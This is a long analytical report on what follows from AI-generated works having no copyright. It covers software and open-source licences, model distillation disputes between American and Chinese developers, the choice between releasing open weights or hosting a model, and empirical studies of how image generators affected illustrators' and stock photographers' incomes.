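A company that keeps improving its product can sell the latest version while copiers sell an old one. Cherny said he finished 22 batches of changes to Claude Code in one day and 27 the day before. If his figures are typical, a copy of the leaked code was out of date almost immediately. But the figures are one employee's account of his own work, and customers may notice little difference even after many small changes.

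Trademarks protect a product's name no matter how the company made the product. In October 2026, developer Brandon Thomas attracted attention with ArtCraft, a set of free programs that imitate Adobe's. He calls his image editor PhotoCraft. Trademark law would probably stop him from calling it Photoshop, so Adobe still gets the customers who look for that name.

Art collectors also pay for the artist's name. Brookings cites an AI-generated work, *Machine Hallucinations*, that sold for more than $270,000 at Christie's in 2025. People who buy paintings don't normally get the copyright, so AI-generated works can sell for high prices even though the law denies them copyright, which the article presents as a contradiction. Collectors pay for the version that the artist sold, and a copy from the internet doesn't replace it, but few illustrators can sell their work this way.

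Copying matters even less when a picture is personal. In March 2025, ChatGPT users rushed to turn photographs of themselves into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio. Few people want to buy a stranger's portrait, so the lack of copyright cost OpenAI almost nothing.

Other people give the work away and earn money from the attention it attracts. An AI artist known as Antrofrog posted a video of a character solving problems with an umbrella, and it spread widely in 2026. Some angry viewers said they would steal the character because it had no copyright. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz writes in *AI has no copyright?* (2026) that many such artists don't care, because they want engagement, and that some invite others to reuse their characters.

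He gives no figures for what they earn. A stranger who posts the video on his own account gets the views and any advertising money, and an artist without copyright can't use copyright law to have the copy removed. The strategy therefore works for her only if viewers come back to her for the next video.

### Leaving AI out of the finished film

Some companies limit AI where they need to own the result. One of the five principles in Netflix's published rules for its production partners is that AI-generated material should be "temporary and not part of the final deliverables", as quoted in StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production*. Producers may use AI for mood boards, reference images and temporary mock-ups if they tell Netflix, according to Cineuropa. They need written approval to include AI output in the finished film or series, or to use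 an actor's likeness, personal data or other people's intellectual property, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*.

These rules fit what Cuntz and colleagues predict, but they don't show that ownership is the reason for them. None of the five principles requires Netflix to be able to own the output. The principles cover copying other people's work, keeping production data safe, and replacing actors or union members without consent. A studio worried only about lawsuits and strikes might write the same rules.

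Requiring approval for AI use also makes more sense than banning it. Netflix loses very little when somebody copies an AI-generated crowd that appears for two seconds, but if AI invents the main character, a toy company might be able to sell dolls of her without paying Netflix.

Video games offer less evidence that companies avoid AI because they can't own its output. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, requires developers to disclose AI content, and Guadamuz (2026) reports in *The future of the creative industries and AI* that the number of games with such a notice has "ballooned". Players can therefore learn how a developer made a game, but Valve's disclosure rule doesn't require anyone to own the art. Game publishers and film insurers may ask for guarantees of ownership in private contracts, so companies may avoid AI over ownership more often than public rules suggest.

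### What software shows

Software is the strongest challenge to the view that companies need copyright, because companies are very quickly replacing human-written code with AI-written code. In *AI has no copyright?*, published on 31 October 2026, Guadamuz collects several estimates of how much code AI writes. Microsoft's chief executive said in early 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. Google reported that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024. OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at about 80%. All three companies sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason to report high figures. A separate industry report estimates that AI writes about 50% of new code.

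Guadamuz argues that if AI works have no copyright, one of the world's most profitable industries is now in the public domain. He thinks that either large amounts of software have no protection or the law has to change, though he also raises the possibility that existing law is already adequate. He points out that the cases people cite against copyright in AI works are all American.

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argues that AI-written code has no usable copyright, whatever its source, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Lemley on the End of Software Copyright* (2026). If the AI system reproduces somebody's private code, the user is infringing and can lose protection even for original parts mixed in. If it reproduces open-source code, the licence may oblige the user to let others copy the program. If the code is new, it has no human author. Lemley still expects the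 software industry to survive, and probably proprietary software too.

The figures don't fully support either argument. Lemley cites surveys in which nearly 90% of programmers use AI tools, but a programmer can use one and still write or restructure much of the code. Google's 75% refers only to new code. Suppose a company has 10 million lines of code that people wrote, adds a million lines a year and deletes nothing. If AI writes 75% of the additions, AI-written code will make up about 7% of the total after one year and 25% after five. The industry's code isn't in the public domain yet, though the share without an owner is probably growing.

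Companies that rush to use AI may still value copyright. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a new program from $1 million to $300,000, but the company loses its copyright. Losing it adds a 10% chance that a rival copies the program and takes $2 million in profit, an expected loss of $200,000. The company should still use AI, because the $700,000 it saves exceeds the $200,000 the copyright was worth.

Guadamuz writes that software companies' licences, valuations, mergers and funding all depend on copyright. Anthropic's response to the leak supports him, since it turned to copyright as soon as its code was no longer secret. The company's legal position would have been much safer if people had written the code.

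ArtCraft, the imitation of Adobe's programs, suggests that even valid copyright protects software less than it used to. Thomas reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released only about two weeks earlier, to help recreate seven Adobe applications (Guadamuz, *Recreating Adobe*, 2026). He says he worked from public specifications and from watching how the programs behave, without copying Adobe's code. Nobody has tested that claim in court, and it isn't clear how much of the work the AI did. But copyright covers a program's code and not what the program does, so if his account is accurate, neither Adobe's copyright nor keeping its code secret prevents the imitation.

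As with the $2 story, cheap imitation limits the value of copyright in the original. One lawyer Jahner interviewed asked why anyone would steal code they could quickly produce themselves.

A company that runs its software as a service has other advantages. Suppose 1,000 shops pay $50 a month for an accounting program that runs on the developer's servers. A rival with the code would still have to store the shops' records safely, keep up with tax rules, answer customers' calls and persuade the shops to move. Secrecy and service contracts can replace most of the protection copyright gave this developer.

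Secrecy and contracts do less to protect a company that sells programs for people to run on their own computers. A copier can try to reconstruct the source code from the program, which used to take months or years. According to Guadamuz, AI considerably reduces that effort. Contracts with customers don't help against someone who gets the program elsewhere.

Open-source projects can't rely on secrecy, because they publish their code. Many use licences that let anyone use the code on condition that they share their changes. That condition is enforceable because copying the code without the licence would infringe copyright. If AI wrote the code and nobody owns it, a company can ignore the condition and keep its improvements to itself. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), from the advocacy group FSFE, calls copyright a "foundational pillar" of the legal framework that supports free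 software. Asay's *Artificial Code* also warns that AI threatens the legal foundations of open source.

AI may weaken these licences even where people wrote the original. In early 2026, a developer used Claude to rewrite chardet, a program that detects how text is encoded, and released the result under a licence with fewer conditions. Other programmers objected because Claude may have learned from the original code. The dispute never reached a court, according to Evren.

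Without copyright, there could be less software for the public to share. *Panel 5*, Tushnet's (2026) notes on an academic conference, records a warning that developers might turn to trade secrets and possibly patents instead. Mondaq's *Can AI Legally Clone Open Source* already advises open-source publishers to consider patents and to release less documentation. A patent can cover what a program does, but volunteers can rarely afford one.

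Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suggested to Jahner that the law could create a separate, limited right for vibe-coded software. Such a right would help companies that sell downloadable programs more than those that already keep their code on a server.

### Which companies gain and which lose?

Platforms fare better than people who sell single works. Suppose 1,000 people each pay Suno $10 a month, hoping to sell background music. If 900 of them sell nothing and copiers undercut the rest, Suno still collects $10,000. It loses revenue only if disappointed subscribers cancel, so users bear most of the risk of copying.

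Companies that buy routine content gain too. Guadamuz expects cafés to switch to AI music because they won't have to pay royalties on songs that nobody owns. He thinks most customers won't notice and may get slightly cheaper coffee. If he is right, the societies that collect royalties will lose income, and so will the songwriters they pay, including those with large catalogues.

Owners of music catalogues have more bargaining power over AI services than a new band with no recordings. The three major record companies sued Suno in 2024 for training on their recordings. Warner later settled and became Suno's partner, and Suno says it has developed its new models with the music industry. Universal and Sony are still suing, so the final terms could be tougher for Suno and its users.

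Characters give established companies a similar advantage. Copyright in Kashtanova's hand-made drawing still covered the parts that remained visible after AI had transformed it. Likewise, if a studio uses AI to generate new scenes with a cartoon character it owns, anyone who copies those scenes also copies the studio's character. A newcomer that generates a character from a prompt probably can't stop others from using it.

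A creator can avoid this problem by drawing her cartoon mouse herself and using AI only to animate him. Guadamuz thinks many characters in popular AI videos would qualify for copyright because artists made them this way. Her mouse will still have to compete with one that people have known since childhood.

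## Does the lack of ownership change which models are released, and how?

The developer of a new model can keep it for its own staff, or offer it as a hosted model and charge for access, as OpenAI and Suno do. It can also release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. Unowned output could affect this choice because customers may pay less for access, the developer may find it harder to sell finished works, and rivals may train their own models on the output.

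### What access is worth

Customers may pay less for an AI tool if rivals can copy what they generate with it, and in Yang and Zhang's economic model, this lower demand tends to reduce investment in quality. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from access, including $20 million from publishers and record labels that sell what they generate. If those customers would pay 15% more for output they could own, the developer misses out on $3 million a year. That would stop it from building a better model only if the model was barely worth building. A song generator could lose a much larger share of its revenue if nearly all its customers hope to sell their songs.

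Lower fees also make open weights slightly more attractive. A developer that releases its weights loses most of its access fees, because other companies can run the model too, but it may gain customers for its other products. If those customers are worth $102 million a year, the developer would host the model itself if access fees came to $103 million, and release the weights if they came to $100 million. Ownership of the output changes the decision only when the two options are about this close in value.

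### Selling access or selling songs

If a developer owned every song its model produced, it could keep the model internal and act as a record label. Suppose it could either sell 1,000 songs to advertisers for $10,000 each or earn $6 million from subscriptions to the model. With copyright, it would make $10 million by selling the songs. Without copyright, other advertisers could copy each song from the first buyer, and sales might bring in only $1 million, so the developer would sell subscriptions instead. In this case, the lack of ownership gives the public access to a model that would otherwise have stayed internal.

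The lack of ownership matters less for products whose workings can be kept secret, such as an investment strategy or a program that runs on the developer's own servers. A developer might keep a model internal to make these products, whether or not copyright protects its output.

Most developers probably wouldn't become publishers even if they could own everything their models produced. Millions of people use ChatGPT for their own purposes, and as a publisher OpenAI would have to guess what each of them wanted. If ownership strongly encouraged developers to keep their models private and sell the output, some should have relied on Britain's 1988 rule for computer-generated works, but there is little sign that anyone has. This is weak evidence, because the rule may favour users over developers and Britain is a small part of the world market.

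### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends many prompts to a strong model, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without ever seeing the strong model's weights.

Developers routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their own larger ones, as Anthropic acknowledged in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly. Outsiders can do this too. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the example of Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers built from Meta's Llama weights and ChatGPT's answers.

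Distillation can shorten a developer's lead over rivals. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $100 million a month until rivals match it. A 12-month lead brings in $1.2 billion, which covers the cost. If distillation shortens the lead to eight months, the developer loses $200 million. It could keep its next model internal, but then it would earn no access fees. Checking customers' identities or hiding the model's reasoning costs much less than giving up those fees.

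Copyright in AI output might not solve this problem. The law could give the copyright to the person who typed the prompt, who in distillation works for the rival. The developer would be in a stronger position if the law made it the first owner. Anthropic's 2024 terms, which Henderson and Lemley quote, transferred its rights in the output only to users who complied with the terms, so it could have kept any rights in the output of users who didn't. Even then, a rival could argue that training on the output is fair use, as AI companies argue about training on books.

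### Who owns the weights?

A model's weights are long lists of numbers that an automated process adjusts until the model gives better answers. Henderson and Lemley think developers probably have no copyright in them. People choose the data and the training method, but they don't choose the billions of values in the weights. Copyright also doesn't cover methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a method for turning a question into an answer.

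Courts protect the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though people can't easily read them. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a programmer first wrote the program in a readable language and software then translated it, whereas nobody ever wrote the weights. This is a good answer for the individual numbers, but a court might still find enough creativity in how a developer selected the data and steered the training, since developers can, for example, train a model to take a particular political viewpoint.

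A developer could also claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. But American law has no separate right in databases, and collecting whatever is on the internet takes little creativity. The claim would also help authors who are suing the developer for copying their books, because the developer would be saying that its model contains the training data.

Whether anyone owns the weights matters most for open-weight models, because their licences depend on copyright, as open-source software licences do. If nobody owns the weights, someone who downloads them from a third party can probably ignore the licence. Meta sent removal requests when unofficial copies of its Llama model appeared on GitHub in 2023, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests.

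A developer that wants to give its weights to small users for free and charge large ones therefore has less control than its licence suggests. This should push it towards hosting the model or giving it away without conditions. Yet developers still try to charge large users. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Large companies may comply because they want technical support, or because even a lawsuit they would win is expensive. Copyright in AI-generated songs and pictures wouldn't necessarily change any of this, because ownership of the weights is a separate legal question.

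### What a contract can stop

Without copyright, developers rely on their terms of use. OpenAI's 2023 terms banned customers from using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had similar rules. Meta's licence for Llama 2 also banned people from using its output to improve other language models. In 2024 Meta dropped that ban for Llama 3.1 and instead required the names of models built with it to start with "Llama".

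Like Suno's download limits, such terms don't bind outsiders. Suppose a student pays for ChatGPT and posts 50,000 answers online, and a company that has never had an account trains a model on them. The company hasn't broken any promise to OpenAI. Developers generally let users share output, so the student may not have broken one either, and even if she had, she couldn't pay for the loss. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) describes buying other people's conversations as harder to stop than direct querying.

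Even a customer who accepted the terms might be free to ignore them. The Copyright Act prevents states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, and state law usually governs contracts. Courts disagree about when the Act overrides a contract.

In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract binds only the parties to it, while copyright binds everyone. Many courts have followed that decision, but in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court saw the claim as an attempt to control copying through a contract.

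Henderson and Lemley think distillation is almost exactly the same situation. They also rely on a 2024 ruling in California that copyright law overrode the social network X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells public posts. The judge thought X was trying to create its own private copyright system for posts it didn't own.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that courts are least likely to enforce bans on competing models, partly because courts also dislike agreements not to compete. They expect bans on fraud or impersonation to be more enforceable, since these protect interests beyond control over copying. They also see some hypocrisy in AI companies that train on everyone else's work and then forbid others to train on theirs.

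These predictions were made before any court had tested an AI company's terms. A developer could well win against a paying customer in a court that follows the Chicago decision. Its case would be stronger still if the two companies had negotiated and signed a contract.

Federal hacking law is another possibility. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a person who may use a computer system doesn't break that law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A company that invents identities to get around a ban has a weaker defence because it had no permission to use the system. But American prosecutors can rarely reach people abroad, according to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American policy. It adds that a trade secret claim is hard to prove because the developer must link its output to the rival's abilities.

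Developers may also fear the precedent they would set by winning in court. A ruling that lets OpenAI enforce its terms against people who collect its output would help websites enforce their terms against OpenAI. No AI developer appears to have sued a rival over distillation so far.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a frequent legitimate customer might also reach. If each exchange cost five cents, the whole campaign would have cost about $800,000, compared with a billion dollars for the model in the earlier example.

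Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, and that one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that it identified the companies from internet addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which is also the accuser. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google has complained of a campaign of over 100,000 requests and calls it intellectual property theft, though if Henderson and Lemley are right, nobody owned the answers.

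The US government has taken the developers' side. In April, a White House memo alleged that China was running an industrial-scale campaign (ASIS International). In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

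American security agencies issued their own warning about distillation in September, and China's commerce ministry replied that the technique is neutral and widely used. The House Homeland Security Committee found that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. But nobody has published an estimate of how good the Chinese models would be without distillation, so we can only guess how large the threat to developers' income is.

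Two bills in Congress address distillation without giving anyone copyright in AI output. One, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have a federal standards agency define a distillation attack and write voluntary guidance on preventing one (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Its Republican sponsor, Pat Harrigan, says China can follow six to 12 months behind the United States for 5% to 10% of the spending, but Johnson gives no source for those figures.

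The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use export controls and sanctions. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed it, but in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the federal government to pass it. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, would "do nothing" about Chinese distillation and suggested that there could be an "American distillation regime" instead.

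So far distillation has visibly changed how companies offer their models, but there is less sign that it has changed which ones they release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Such measures also take features away from honest customers.

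### Stronger reasons to open or close a model

Safety can outweigh all of this. The House Homeland Security Committee describes Mythos Preview, an American model, as "deemed too dangerous for general release". Five months later, an American developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good at building complete cyberattacks. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Zhipu and the developer of Mythos Preview made opposite choices about releasing models with similar abilities, and the ownership of songs or pictures doesn't help explain either one.

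Computing costs and competition also affect whether a company releases its model's weights. A company that hosts its model pays for the computing behind every answer, while one that releases the weights can leave that cost to users. The committee found that American businesses choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. It considers open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, in which state funds and subsidised computing cover heavy losses. The committee is not a neutral observer of China, but a developer with that kind of support can give its weights away whether or not its users own what they generate.

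Governments can also change the choice directly. According to the committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

Chinese companies release many open-weight models, while leading American developers mostly sell access. Subsidies and competition for foreign customers explain this difference more easily than ownership law does. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that ownership encourages open release, even though some Chinese courts have protected AI pictures and American law is stricter about authorship.

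### What data would settle it

None of the economic studies discussed so far isolates the effect of output ownership on model release. The effect on access fees would be easiest to measure. If Britain abolishes its 1988 rule, a company that sells an image generator could compare British and Irish subscriptions before and after the change, separating customers who sell their pictures from those who don't. If subscriptions clearly fell only among British sellers, that would suggest that ownership matters to them.

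To study how ownership affects releases, researchers would need a list of models with their training costs, abilities, licences and dates, and the share of income from customers who resell output. They could then check whether, after a ruling on ownership, developers of music and image models changed their plans more than developers of models for translation or medical records did. The list would have to include models that companies never released, which outsiders seldom hear about. Because developers usually release a model in many countries at once, a change in one country's law may also affect their decisions too little to detect.

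## What happens to the incomes of human creators?

Refusing copyright to AI output has opposing effects on human creators' incomes. It gives clients who need to own what they commission a reason to hire a person, but it also lets clients who don't need ownership copy AI pictures for free.

A client will pay a human illustrator up to roughly the cost of the AI alternative, plus the value to the client of owning the picture and getting a better one. Suppose a toy company wants a mascot. Generating one with AI costs $20, an illustrator's version is worth $100 more for its quality, and owning the character is worth $3,000 because the company can then stop rivals from selling the same doll. The illustrator can charge up to $3,120. If the company could also own the AI mascot, she could charge no more than $120.

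A café that wants a picture for its menu gains nothing from owning it. If AI pictures had owners, the café could still generate its own for $20, so it would pay the illustrator up to $120. Because AI pictures have no owners, the café may find a suitable one to copy for free, which lowers the most it would pay her to $100. Denying copyright therefore raises the most she can charge the toy company by $3,000 and lowers the most she can charge the café by $20. Competition from other illustrators would keep her actual fees below these limits.

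The loss at the café is small because generating a picture is already so cheap. Image generators hurt her there no matter who owns the pictures.

### Employers who want to own things

Cory Doctorow, a novelist who campaigns on copyright, makes the optimistic case in *Supreme Court saves artists from AI*, a March 2026 post on his blog Pluralistic. He argues that media companies would love to replace writers and artists with AI, but they also want copyright, which covers only human contributions. He expects some of them to have AI write a script and then pay a writer a little to "polish" it, in which case the company would own only the writer's changes.

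In August 2023, after a district court ruled against Stephen Thaler, Cory Doctorow wrote in Pluralistic's *Everything Made By an AI Is In the Public Domain* that if companies have to choose between never paying workers and owning what they sell, "our bosses will pay us all day long". He thought the ruling gave Hollywood's striking writers a lot of leverage.

Doctorow is much less keen on a new right to charge AI companies for training. A few studios, publishers and record labels dominate their industries, so they could make every creator sign that right over to get work. He compares granting it to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies will take. But no employer can make a worker sign away the public-domain status of AI output, because it is "a legal fact, not a legal right".

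Doctorow makes a good point about bargaining, though Congress could still change the law. He also overestimates how many people a company has to hire to get the ownership it wants. Suppose three artists design the characters for an animated series and seven paint the backgrounds. If the studio only cares about owning the characters, it can keep the three designers and generate the backgrounds with AI. If it expects nobody to detect its use of AI, it may not keep the designers either.

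The rule can also hurt artists who use AI themselves. ArtsJournal's *The Supreme Court Just Unleashed the Era of Radioactive Artist IP* (2026) warns against treating the outcome as a victory for creators. The harder cases about how artists work with AI are still unresolved. An illustrator who generates a rough mascot and paints over it may be unable to tell the toy company exactly what it would own. The company might then offer her much less than $3,120.

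### What Hollywood's writers negotiated

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, won its first detailed terms on AI after its 2023 strike. Members approved a new contract on 24 April 2026 (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). The contract runs until May 2030 and keeps all the AI protections from 2023, according to the WGA's summary (2026).

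The most valuable of these terms concerns pay. Under the contract, AI is not a writer and its text is not "literary material". *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the union's eastern branch (WGAE), explains that a studio therefore can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay her only a rewrite fee. Suppose a screenplay pays $100,000 and a rewrite pays $40,000. The studio must pay the writer $100,000 even if AI wrote the first draft, so it can't use AI to save the $60,000 difference. The AI draft can't reduce her screen credit either.

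Under the WGA contract, studios can still give writers AI-generated text to work from, but they have to disclose that AI produced it, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* reports that a writer can use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't make her use it.

A studio can also refuse to let a writer use AI if doing so might weaken the script's copyright, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike*, from the labour-relations consultancy LRI Online, argues that the agreement's AI terms aren't necessarily a union win, because studios wanted human authors anyway so they could own the scripts.

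The lack of copyright in AI output may explain why studios accepted that people must write the scripts, but it doesn't explain the pay rule. A writer who thoroughly rewrites an AI draft gives the studio copyright in her rewriting whether she is paid $40,000 or $100,000. Copyright law gives the studio a reason to hire her, but she gets the extra $60,000 because of the union.

The 2026 contract adds a requirement that a studio tell the union when it licenses scripts for AI training. The union can then ask to discuss the deal, including payment to writers, "if any". According to the contract text in the WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026), the requirement applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and the resulting AI system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trains a private system on its own scripts doesn't have to give this notice. Doctorow's warning about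 training rights looks sound here, since the studio collects the fee and the term doesn't guarantee writers a share.

The contract protects pay for each job but not the number of jobs. Most minimum rates will rise by about 11% in total over the four years. In its summary, the union also mentions an "industry contraction" that has reduced the number of jobs, but doesn't say how much of this, if any, is due to AI. Actors ratified their own four-year contract in June 2026. Their union's leaders say it protects them against synthetic performers.

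These terms also make it harder to tell how copyright law affects screenwriters, because the pay rule would still apply until 2030 even if Congress gave AI scripts full copyright. Illustrators and photographers who sell their work online usually have no such contract, and most of the research on AI and creative work is about them.

### Selling pictures next to a machine

Most of that research covers the image generators of 2022 and 2023, when users could spot AI pictures by errors such as extra fingers. The results are out of date because today's generators compete much more strongly with human creators.

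Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large website that sells stock images. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if their makers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site still banned AI images of real brands, so the economists could compare searches such as "tennis ball", where AI images could appear, with searches for brands such as Starbucks. They tracked 1,841 search terms, covering about 3.3 million images.

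Once the site accepted AI images, the number of new images per month more than doubled. Total sales rose by about 48%, but sales of images made without AI fell by about 32%. The number of artists adding such images fell by 22%. (These percentages convert the study's results properly. Its introduction gives some smaller figures because it reads changes in logarithms as if they were percentages.)

The study doesn't measure artists' income, but the site charges the same for every image and pays artists a fixed share, so the fall in sales is a fair guide to the income they lost. If sales fell by 32% and the number of artists by 22%, the artists who stayed sold about 12% fewer images each. This estimate is rough, partly because the data show only whether an image ever sold, not how often.

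The number of artists adding images made without AI fell by about 16% in the six months after the announcement, before they had any AI competition on the site. Those who stopped may have expected to lose sales, or may have left in protest.

Legal requirements seem to have slightly slowed the exit of artists working without AI. A picture showing a person needs a signed release from the model, which is a difficult rule to apply to AI images because the person shown doesn't exist but might resemble someone who does. In markets made up mainly of pictures of people, about 20% of the artists working without AI left, compared with 24% elsewhere. Their sales fell by about the same amount in both, so the requirement doesn't seem to have protected their income. The difference in exits could also mean that AI was still bad at drawing people.

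Denying copyright to AI images should matter very little in the stock image market. Customers license human-made photographs without owning them, so they lose nothing by choosing an AI picture that nobody owns. Stock artists therefore faced full competition from AI, with almost none of the benefit that Doctorow describes.

### Fewer posts and less attention

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime and manga art. In October 2022, a subscription service called NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. It suited single illustrations better than comics, because a comic's characters need to look the same in every panel. AI soon accounted for about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics, so the paper compares illustrators with comic artists.

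By March 2023, illustrators who had been on the site before the launch were uploading about 10% less than comic artists, relative to earlier trends. The drop was 14% for those who regularly linked to places where people could buy their work. Each illustration also attracted about 30% fewer bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like.

Illustrators earn nothing directly from bookmarks, but many make their living from the small share of admirers who pay them. Suppose 1,000 people bookmark an illustrator's work each month and 1% of them take out a $5 monthly subscription, which brings in $50 a month. With 30% fewer bookmarks, that falls to $35. If the viewers she loses are the least interested ones, who rarely subscribe, her income falls by less.

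The estimate of lost attention could also be too high. If some viewers tired of AI illustrations and started reading comics instead, the gap in attention between the two groups would widen by more than illustrators lost.

The most productive 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less productive half uploaded about 7% more. Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that beginners may have used AI for sketches or details, but they can't observe such use in their data. Fewer than 0.5% of established creators switched to posting mostly AI pictures.

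Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found a larger effect on another art website, DeviantArt. In November 2022 the site introduced its own image generator and, by default, made every artwork on the site available to train it. It reversed the default after two days, but many artists were still angry. Digital artists who didn't use AI then posted 21% fewer works than expected from the trend among people who make jewellery, dolls and other crafts by hand. (A different statistical method gives 12%, which could be due to chance.)

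Kim and colleagues think Lin's figure is larger than theirs because she studied artists whose work the site had featured. Prolific, popular artists also cut back most on Pixiv. The dispute over AI training probably contributed too.

Lin then checked the Instagram accounts of 1,467 of the artists and found no clear drop in posts. They were apparently making as much art as before but keeping some of it off DeviantArt. A fall in DeviantArt posts therefore doesn't necessarily mean a fall in output or income, although hiding work makes artists less visible to the game and animation companies that look for them there.

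About 11% of Lin's artists used AI, and those already on the site posted 55% to 60% more after the generator arrived. That adoption rate is not directly comparable with the much lower one for Pixiv, because Lin counted anyone who had labelled a single work as AI-made, while Kim and colleagues counted only people who used AI for more than half their posts.

### A market where artists earned more

The results were much better for artists on Mihuashi, a Chinese website where customers commission pictures. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* uses almost 200,000 orders from January 2022 to February 2023. In October 2022, three days after NovelAI launched its image generator, hackers leaked it, and people in China could use it for free. The study compares full-length drawings of anime characters, which the generator did well, with wallpapers, which it did badly.

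The study's figures for prices (down 64%), orders (up 121%) and revenue (up 56%) are changes in logarithms, like the ones in Goldberg and Lam's introduction. Read as ordinary percentages, they would be inconsistent, because the changes in prices and orders would together cut revenue by about 20%. The table converts all three into ordinary percentages.

| | All orders, as published | All orders, converted | Completed orders | Personal orders | Commercial orders |
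|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −64% | −47% | −39% | −63% | −9% |
| Number of orders | +121% | +235% | +223% | 19 times as many | +48% |
| Revenue | +56% | +76% | +97% | 7 times as much | +34% |

Customers pay only when the work is finished, and artists completed only about a third of orders, so completed orders are the best guide to what artists earned. Revenue from completed orders roughly doubled. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of these orders, so newcomers with an image generator didn't take over the market.

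More revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher hourly pay. Suppose an artist used to draw ten characters a month for 1,000 yuan each, spending ten hours on each. If her work changed in line with the completed orders in the study, she would now draw about 32 a month for 610 yuan each and earn about 19,500 yuan instead of 10,000. If AI halves the time per picture, her pay rises from 100 to 122 yuan an hour. If she still draws everything by hand, it falls to 61 yuan an hour and she has to work 320 hours a month. The study doesn't record who used AI or how long the work took.

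The study also compares only two types of picture, so it can't show how much they might have diverged by chance. The prices are the lowest figure in each customer's stated budget, not what the customer finally paid. A doubling of revenue is probably too large to be due to chance, but the precise numbers are not very reliable.

### Why the results disagree

AI brought new business to both the stock site and Mihuashi, but it went to different people. Stock customers pick a finished image, so an AI picture replaces a photograph. On Mihuashi, customers hire an artist, ask for changes and pay at the end. The image generators of 2022 couldn't make small corrections on request, so these customers still needed artists, who could use the generators themselves. The artists' advantage has shrunk because people can now ask a chatbot to revise a picture.

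Lower prices also helped only where many people had wanted a picture but couldn't afford one. On Mihuashi, personal orders for character drawings rose sharply once the drawings became cheap. Prices on the stock image site stayed the same, and Pixiv's viewers were already looking at illustrations for free, so lower prices couldn't attract customers to either site.

National statistics show less harm than the art websites do. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compared American artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to AI, using data from 2017 to 2024. It found little sign of lower earnings through 2023, and some estimates were slightly positive. The evidence on jobs was mixed. In some comparisons, the more exposed occupations had slower job growth in 2023.

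This is only partly reassuring. Makridis measures exposure to language models such as ChatGPT, so an occupation could score low and still face strong competition from image generators. One of his two main sources is a survey of employers, so it leaves out the self-employed people who sell on sites like Pixiv.

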